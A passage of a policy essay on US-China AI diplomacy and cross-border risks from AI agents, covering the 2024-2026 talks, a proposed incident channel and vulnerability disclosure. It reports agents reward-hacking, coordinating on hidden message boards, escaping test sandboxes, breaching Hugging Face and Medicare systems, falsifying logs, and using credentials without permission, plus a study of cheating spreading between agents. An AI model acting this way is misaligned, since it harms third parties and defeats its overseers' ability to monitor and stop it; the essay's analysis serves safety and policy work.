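# Safety of AI agents between the United States and China: why cooperation is hard and what rules could look like

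## AI agents and the US-China talks so far

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. In September 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel, a direct line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Each government wrote only three sentences about it that month. The subject is pressing because AI systems now carry out long tasks on computers and networks with little human oversight, and when one goes wrong, the damage can spread to other countries.

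### What an agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, networks or accounts, with little human supervision. A chatbot only answers its user, but the same model can run either one. They differ mostly in what the developer has connected the model to and whether a person looks at each output before it takes effect.

An office manager who needs a room for thirty people in Chicago on 12 March, for under $1,200, might ask a chatbot and get a list of venues and perhaps a draft email. She would still phone the venues, pay the deposit and write to the guests herself. If a venue on the list did not exist, she would find out when she called.

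Now suppose the manager gives the same sentence to an agent. The software around the model adds a list of tools to her request: a web browser, her email account, her calendar and a company payment card. The model produces a first step, a search for venues. The software runs the search and feeds the results back to the model as new text, which the model uses to produce the next step. This loop might repeat a hundred times. The agent opens the venues' pages, drops those over budget, checks the date against the calendar and starts filling in a booking form. Then the booking site requires a login. An old message in the manager's mailbox, which the agent can access, contains a colleague's password. Using it would finish the job, but nobody has told the agent whether it may. Suppose it logs in, pays, sends thirty invitations and reports that the room is booked. The manager reads that one-line report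 and learns about the other steps only if she looks them up.

Booking a meeting room is too minor to report to a government, but the agent entered someone's account without permission, and the booking site may well run on a server in another country. Each step also started from the result of the one before, so a mistake at step ten would have affected every later step. In a harder task, such as looking for weak points in a network, the obstacle would be a security barrier instead of a login page. The worst outcome is usually called loss of control, which means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it.

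Official language does not yet deal with agents specifically. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, quotes the State Department's definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have set. An agent also carries out the decisions. The word "agent" does not appear in the passages on AI that the two governments published in September 2026 or in China's accounts of the leaders' meeting in November. The two governments' agreements refer to "AI" or "super intelligence", so anyone who wants them to cover agents will have to make the case.

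### Why these two countries, and how far apart they are

After visiting Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump told Fox News that the AI race was "mostly the two of us", according to a transcript in the Geopolitechs newsletter piece *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He was right that the race is mainly between the two countries. At the end of 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the leading frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months.

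American officials describe the gap in stronger terms. Trump said in the same interview that the United States was leading "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", though he granted that they had a very advanced industry. In November, Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both men have an interest in claiming a lead, and neither gave a measurement of it.

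The exact size of the gap between American and Chinese models probably matters less for safety than they suggest. A model some months behind the best can still run an agent that breaks into systems or helps defend them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Its head, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, and the team then fought the attack with an open Chinese model (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Chinese model was good enough for that work, whatever the gap was at the time. If the gap stays at some months, a capability that worries Washington in an American model will soon be in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

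### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between government officials, and only these talks can commit a government to anything. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks include only outside experts.

The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, part of a series that began in 2023, is an example of talks that mix officials and non-officials. In Beijing on 25 August 2026, Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks discussed AI, political trust and trade with American participants including the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Unofficial talks produced a consensus document in October 2025, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York (NCUSCR, 2026). Its American and Chinese participants agreed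 that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", at a time when the two governments were holding no AI talks of their own. Such a statement is easy to sign and not binding, but it lets officials see which wording the other side's experts will accept.

Camp and Bachman wanted more scientists and technical experts in both kinds of unofficial talks to identify the technical problems and their solutions. The first official meeting on AI shows why they might have wanted this.

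### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Six months later, the White House said that both leaders had "affirmed the need to convene" government experts on the risks of advanced AI systems. According to Geopolitechs, China's statement on the experts' meeting also referred to carrying out what the two leaders had agreed in San Francisco. Both governments therefore agreed that experts should meet, but they agreed much less on what the experts should discuss.

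The United States and China held their first government-to-government dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no joint statement, project or rules. Each side wrote its own summary, with the Americans calling the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese calling them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Each summary included only its own side's complaints. The White House said the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese side said it had objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI sector, including export controls, which legally limit the sale of chips abroad.

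The two delegations were led by officials with different specialties. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. An American who wanted to compare methods of testing models would therefore have faced a delegation led by officials whose job was relations with America.

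On the American side, Chhabra and Center were security and foreign-policy officials responsible for technology. The Chinese delegation included diplomats as well as officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Cyberspace Administration. The two sides differed in who was in charge and in what they thought the meeting was for. Geopolitechs reads the Chinese approach as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, much as climate talks had been, and the American one as specialised risk management. If that reading is right, the two governments could judge the same meeting differently. On that reading, China gained something simply from holding the meeting, while the United States needed answers about AI, and there is no sign that it got many.

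The one firm result came from the leaders, when Biden and Xi met for the last time, in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed the need "to maintain human control" over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs treats this as the first time the two countries confirmed at leaders' level, in formal language, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. Camp and Bachman describe the results of the process up to then as modest, and Lima as its most significant advance.

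The Lima statement is narrower than people tend to remember. Its announced wording covers decisions on the *use* of nuclear weapons, whereas Camp and Bachman paraphrase it as a promise to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons *systems*. The wording leaves open how much AI may do in warning of an attack or in advising the person who decides. It also includes no way for either country to know whether the other is keeping to it. The statement is still the best precedent the two governments have, partly because neither had to reveal anything or give up a system it had announced.

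### Beijing and New York, 2026

The official talks then stopped. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the following month Vice President JD Vance warned an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development. In April 2025 Camp and Bachman wrote that the new administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue the AI dialogue. The administration turned out to be lukewarm about it, and for more than a year the two governments dealt with AI mainly by arguing over chips.

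The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had published its own list of results two days earlier, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but it had still not formally announced any AI dialogue when Guo spoke.

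American confirmation came in television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would start talking and would set up a protocol on best practices, so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". This is a worry about theft and misuse by outsiders, and has little to do with agents that escape their own operators' control. Guo had spoken of improving the governance of AI for the sake of human civilisation. Trump sounded doubtful. He told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while competing and that "it does not really work that way too much", but a few sentences later he said that "we want to have some guardrails". After the Beijing summit, China had put a dialogue in writing and two senior Americans had acknowledged it, but they had not agreed on what it was about.

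It was also unclear which forum such a dialogue would belong to. The summit's main economic result was a Board of Trade for goods that neither side considers sensitive. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, pointed out that this left the hardest questions "outside the room", and listed AI among them, along with advanced chips and Taiwan. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet on AI before Xi's visit to Washington. Scholars at CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that China had yet to publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, so much of the proposed agenda was coming from the Americans. The events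 of the next two months bore this out.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng ended up discussing AI as part of their economic and trade consultations in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg reported that China's commerce ministry later called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI. That can only mean the first under this administration or in this format, since the two countries had held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent said the United States had suggested that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security, which is the only concrete proposal anyone has described.

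Economic officials led both sides this time, so the delegations were no longer mismatched at the top, as they had been in Geneva. But testing AI models is not part of the job of a treasury secretary or a vice premier for the economy. The technical experts whom Camp and Bachman wanted in the talks were no closer to leading them than they had been in 2024.

### The two texts of September 2026

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", adding that this was also China's position. Hours later, beside Trump at the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". By China's account, Xi said in their talks that day that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse and abuse (Stan, 2026,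 *‘Always under human control’*). These public remarks alone gave little reason to expect much in writing.

Yet each government published a passage on AI, within about a day of the other. The American version is part of The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet posted late on 25 September. The Chinese version came out on 26 September, both from the State Council and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh item. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages one after the other.

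| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
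| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | a bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | none | none |

The sentences match so closely that the negotiators very likely worked from a common draft. The remaining differences are more interesting because someone must have chosen or at least accepted them.

The most visible difference is the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. But China's text of 26 September uses "AI" throughout. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the Chinese-language account of the November meeting, Xi speaks of *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, while Trump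 speaks of *chaoji zhineng*, super intelligence, when listing areas for more cooperation. China has not adopted "super intelligence" in its own wording, and perhaps agreed only that the United States could use it.

The difference between "SI" and "AI" hardly matters for now, because American officials use the terms as synonyms. But most people who work on AI use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond human ability. A cautious official could therefore argue that an agent that stole a password and entered a foreign network had not caused an "SI incident". A one-line statement that both terms cover the same systems would rule out that argument, but neither government has published one.

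The dates in the two texts overlap, since a November meeting satisfies both, though one in October would have satisfied only the American text. The word "next" is more informative because it implies that both governments count the New York talks as the first exchange. The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese described it as something the two sides had agreed to create. Both said they had "agreed to establish" the channel, so as of 26 September it was still a promise. Neither government had stated which office would answer or what would oblige the other government to call. Berkowitz noted at once that it was unclear what kind of incident would qualify.

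The Chinese text included a second promise about communication, that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The text does not connect this promise with AI. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw all these working-level arrangements as an effort to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized", as quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

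The two governments also described the result differently in the days after. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), China presented the talks as a way to advance the technology. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China has argued for years that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. A strictly bilateral arrangement lets both governments avoid that dispute for now.

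### November 2026

On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted. He said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also described the channel as a way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The threshold for which incidents to report had changed again. The American proposal in New York had covered incidents that bear on national security, the fact sheet referred to "SI incidents" without qualification, and Bessent now specified "serious" ones. None of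 this wording came from China, which in particular had not confirmed in writing the exchange of testing methods that Washington expected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's official English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the technology's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The English version omits Trump's mention of super intelligence. Both the English and Chinese accounts report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but neither mentions the incident channel, testing methods or military uses of AI.

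The best-known result of Shenzhen therefore rests on the American side's account. Back in Washington on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. In Lima, a similar idea, limited to nuclear weapons, at least went into a formal announcement whose wording people can still look up and debate.

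It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place separately from the leaders' meeting. China's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a separate session on AI. Bessent predicted that the summit itself would advance the dialogue, which suggests that Washington might count the presidents' conversation, or talks held around it, as the exchange. The lack of a public report is weak evidence that no separate session took place, because the September discussion was held within trade consultations and officials can meet without announcing it. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026.

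## Deciding which agent failures endanger both countries

The two governments need to know which failures would hurt both countries before they can define an incident for their new channel. An arrangement built around Bessent's worry, that outsiders get hold of powerful models, would not cover an agent that escapes human control inside the company that made it.

An agent failure can cross a border in four ways. The agent may leave its assigned task and enter systems in another country. A criminal or a terrorist may direct it at foreign targets. Agents may pick up harmful behavior from one another through websites, code or records they all read. Or the people affected may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. These can overlap, and the largest case of 2026 involved all but the second.

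Diplomats can call almost any accident a common threat. A danger should count as shared only if both governments would be worse off no matter whose agent caused it, and if neither could hope to gain by letting it happen to the other.

### Agents that leave their task

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The test computers were supposed to have no open internet access. Some of the exercises may have no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and nearly all the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

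Agents stuck on such exercises set up a message board inside OpenAI's network, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. On 8 July some of them reached the public internet. The break-in at Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. This was loss of control in the plain sense, because OpenAI did not intend the attack and, not having noticed it, could not stop it.

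The published numbers differ because they count different things. Hugging Face's figure of more than 17,000 refers to recorded events, not agents. The count of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, that roughly 1,200 of these used the main message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work. OpenAI's own report gave no number of agents, but the company said that METR's figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

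There is one count, and OpenAI accepts it, but it is still an estimate. Wijk and colleagues looked almost only at the week from 7 to 13 July, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The count implies that at most a few per cent of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI launches tens of thousands at a time, so a few per cent was still many agents.

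The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI would score the exercises, so that they could trick the scoring software. They had already found the answers by cheating, and were acting on the mistaken assumption that the software would also check how they had found them, so the intrusion gained them nothing. The agents went to Hugging Face because it seemed a likely place to find useful material, not because anyone had picked it as a victim. A server in Shanghai would have done just as well if it had looked as promising.

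OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Another alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in the next day, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's live systems.

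The second case began earlier, on 24 May, but became public later. Agents posted on DseWiki, a dormant German website where programmers could edit pages freely, to trade test answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and ways of hiding what they were doing. Willison, who went through the published data, puts about 13,000 of the edits in the week from 16 June. A human moderator had noticed the spam and cleaned it up on 2 June. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that when the moderator deleted more pages later that month, the agents made backup copies.

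Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while looking for this kind of activity. They counted more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages signed with 3,700 different names. Neither figure is a count of agents, since one agent can sign with several names. The damage was slight, though the moderator would disagree.

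Reuters also reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published on 4 September. The company acknowledged it the next day. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and disclosed its part within a day of making the connection, but it had classed the wiki as model misalignment, meaning that the model pursued aims its developer had not intended. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes this distinction and OpenAI's admission that its disclosure practices for misalignment needed to expand. Because the classification determined whether OpenAI told anyone outside the company, a government that defined incidents the same way would have had no incident to report to Germany.

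In the third case, a single agent had the ordinary task of researching medical spending. On 19 June, Canberra time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government institute. It then broke into the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September they emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tips from the public. Nobody there looked at the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it only nine days after it arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had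 reached patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more guarded when he disclosed the breach in late September, saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

| | Hugging Face | DseWiki | Medicare statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July | 24 May | 19 June |
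| Agents | about 700 in the attack | unknown (3,700 names) | one |
| Harm | 41 servers entered, credentials and private code taken | site overrun with messages | non-public data taken, no patient records as far as known |
| When the site's operator noticed | by 13 July | 2 June | September, from OpenAI's email |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | weeks before 4 September | by 12 August |
| When the public knew | 16 July | 4 September | late September |

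The German and Australian cases crossed borders between friendly countries, and in the Hugging Face break-in, an American company's agents attacked a company based in New York. None of the victims was Chinese. A Chinese official could fairly reply that this is an American problem, and that the US government should solve it before asking other countries to help.

OpenAI is not the only company whose agents have misbehaved. METR has documented dozens of such incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that left their test environments to cheat, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has also described a test by the outside firm Irregular, in which a model reached the internet because of a configuration mistake, entered a live website and used login details it found there. Irregular told OpenAI that models from other labs had been involved in related incidents in the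 same testing environment. These incidents show that the problem extends beyond one company, but not that it has reached Chinese companies.

Second, OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The company has an obvious interest in suggesting that other developers will have accidents like its own, but the forecast is hard to dismiss because Chinese models follow American ones so closely. For now, American developers pose most of the danger to everyone else. That probably makes Beijing more eager to receive warnings than Washington is to send them, though this imbalance is likely to change as Chinese companies run more agents of the same strength.

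The case for a shared danger is much stronger for agent failures that break things than for those that leak information, because a leak harms one country and may benefit the other. The agent in Australia obtained non-public government data. If it had taken the same kind of data from a Chinese ministry, some people in Washington would have wanted to read it, and the same would be true in Beijing if a Chinese agent got into an American agency. An agent that disables a hospital, a bank or a power station benefits nobody, and the developer's government gets the blame. However, all three cases of 2026 were closer to leaks.

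### Agents under a criminal's or terrorist's direction

These cases are relevant to Bessent's worry about non-state actors, even though no criminal or terrorist was behind any of them. They show how much agents can do with nobody steering them, and someone who deliberately directed agents at a target would presumably be able to do at least as much.

Anyone who wanted to repeat the Hugging Face attack would first need a similar model. The attack was mostly the work of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and it was running without its usual safeguards. The agents also used an enormous amount of computing, and investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access just to study what had happened. A gang could not have repeated the attack in July with a subscription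 and a laptop. How long that remains true depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up, since nobody can recall such a model or force its users to keep its safeguards on.

Neither government would want a terrorist group to have several hundred agents that can break into servers, because neither could count on being spared. Their shared interest in stopping criminals is less clear. A gang that robs only foreigners does its own government little harm, and a government that dislikes the victims may be slow to act. Agents make such a gang somewhat riskier to tolerate, because it can turn them on domestic targets at any time. Even so, the two governments can agree on the phrase "non-state actors" while thinking of different people.

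American officials tend to see Chinese open-weight models as helping criminals, but they can also help defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used one to investigate an intrusion. Its own monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had detected the intrusion. Commercial models could not help reconstruct the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting real attack commands from an attacker. The security team instead used GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The team worked through the logs in hours rather than the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in them outside the company.

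GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face analyze the attack, but some accounts overstated its role. Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack and understand its scope. The disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the analysis and does not name the model used for detection. Hugging Face also said explicitly that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

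The episode is inconvenient for both governments. If the United States persuaded China to keep its strongest models closed, attackers would lose a tool, but so would defenders like Hugging Face's security team. China, however, cannot treat the episode as proof that open models are safe. GLM-5.2 was useful here because nobody could refuse the team's requests, and a criminal would look for the same property.

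### Agents that spread faults to one another

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not initially set out to do so. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents too readily trusting goals that other agents pass to them.

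An anecdote like this cannot show whether contact with other agents causes bad behaviour, since agents with impossible tasks may have been ready to cheat anyway. Vaid (2026), of Harvard Business School, tested for this effect directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. They cover 20,111 agents, counting an agent that worked through three rounds three times.

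Each agent received a programming problem in which one test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task as specified. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, which meant writing code that produced the wrong answer. An honest agent could either fail the test or report the fault.

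Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled with whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in their instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

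Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

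The experiment that comes closest to showing how a failure could spread across borders used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

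These results make it plausible that a fault could pass between American and Chinese agents if they read the same material. DseWiki was a public page that any agent with internet access could have read. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, as did a small model from Meta. Both models gave single written replies instead of working as full agents, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a Chinese agent would behave in real work.

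But the study also gives reasons to doubt that faults spread far. When Vaid gave the agents in the networks a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. In a separate test, an agent that had seen a cheat accepted was more likely to cheat on its next problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). The gap nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. The cheating spread through a shared workspace and mostly stayed there.

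Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Copying cheats therefore looks like a fault a developer can train away, although Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Breaking a rule in a programming exercise is also very different from breaking into a foreign server. Vaid tested nothing like such a break-in, and no experiment mixed agents from different developers in one team.

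If agents did spread faults across borders, both governments would lose, and neither could aim a fault at the other without risking its own agents. This would clearly be a shared danger. But there is less evidence that this failure crosses borders than there is for any of the others, so it is better suited to joint research than to emergency alerts.

### Accidents that look like attacks

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers and that the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents used, but considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions. It assumed an attacker in both cases and did not list an out-of-control test at an American laboratory as a possibility.

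OpenAI did not suspect it either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could establish that they were looking at the same event only by comparing private records.

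They were on good terms and did business with each other. Suppose instead that the servers had belonged to a hospital network in Guangzhou. Its technicians would have seen thousands of hostile actions over a weekend, coming from American addresses and moving from machine to machine as a skilled intruder would. If Beijing had called Washington on 14 July to ask whether the United States was responsible, American officials could have said no in good faith and been wrong about where the agents came from, because OpenAI itself did not find out for another six days. Goodwill between governments cannot make up for a developer not knowing what its agents are doing. In the Australian case, the company took almost eight weeks to notice and another four to write to the agency.

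Some of the usual clues to intent also mislead. Investigators treat concealment as a sign of intent, since an intruder who hides his tracks presumably knows he should not be there. In July, agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained some faked output, all of it on a small scale. Yet Greenblatt found that the agents were trying to fool the scoring software and only rarely seemed to aim at deceiving people. A foreign intelligence service that obtained such a transcript would have trouble believing that.

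The evidence in the German case was weaker still. The researchers relied on the names the agents gave themselves, traffic from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and later visits to the site by OpenAI employees. This evidence persuaded most people, and OpenAI soon confirmed that the agents were its own. But anyone can sign a message with OpenAI's name or rent a server from Microsoft. Without the confirmation, a suspicious government could have explained away nearly all of the evidence.

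Of the four failures, this one is the strongest example of a danger that both countries share. The original harm can be minor, and it hardly matters whose agent caused it. If one government retaliates for an attack that never took place, it carries out a real attack on the other. Both then face a crisis that neither wanted and neither seems likely to gain from.

A government could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. A state that hacks its rival could blame a runaway agent, and if the victim accepted that excuse, it would suffer all the damage while the attacker went unpunished. Each government therefore has good reason to doubt the other's claims of an accident, even though it would want its own to be believed.

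## Handling cybersecurity when each side suspects the other

China and the United States doubt each other's claims of an accident largely because each thinks the other hacks it on purpose. The worst agent failures of 2026 were break-ins, and Washington's first concern for Xi's September visit was how to curb AI-directed cyberattacks, according to *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (Stan, 2026). Yet the two governments barely cooperate on cybersecurity, and their earlier cooperation did not last. Both defend networks at home and break into networks abroad, using the same knowledge for each.

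### One flaw under two sets of rules

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, and a patch repairs it. A good description of the flaw is often enough to write either the exploit or the patch. An American who warns a Chinese power company about a flaw in its control software may therefore also reveal how to attack any American power company that runs the same software unpatched.

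In the spring of 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for strong security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

In American practice, whoever finds a software flaw decides whom to tell. Anthropic reported a flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers and described it publicly after they fixed it. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

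Users remain exposed until they install a patch, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Suppose a firewall maker in Hangzhou had found the OpenBSD flaw because its own product runs on that system. Under rules in force since September 2021, the company would have to verify the flaw, tell OpenBSD's maintainers immediately and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to the law firm Garrigues. The report must cover the affected version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the ministry's National Vulnerability Database passes this information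 on to other state bodies.

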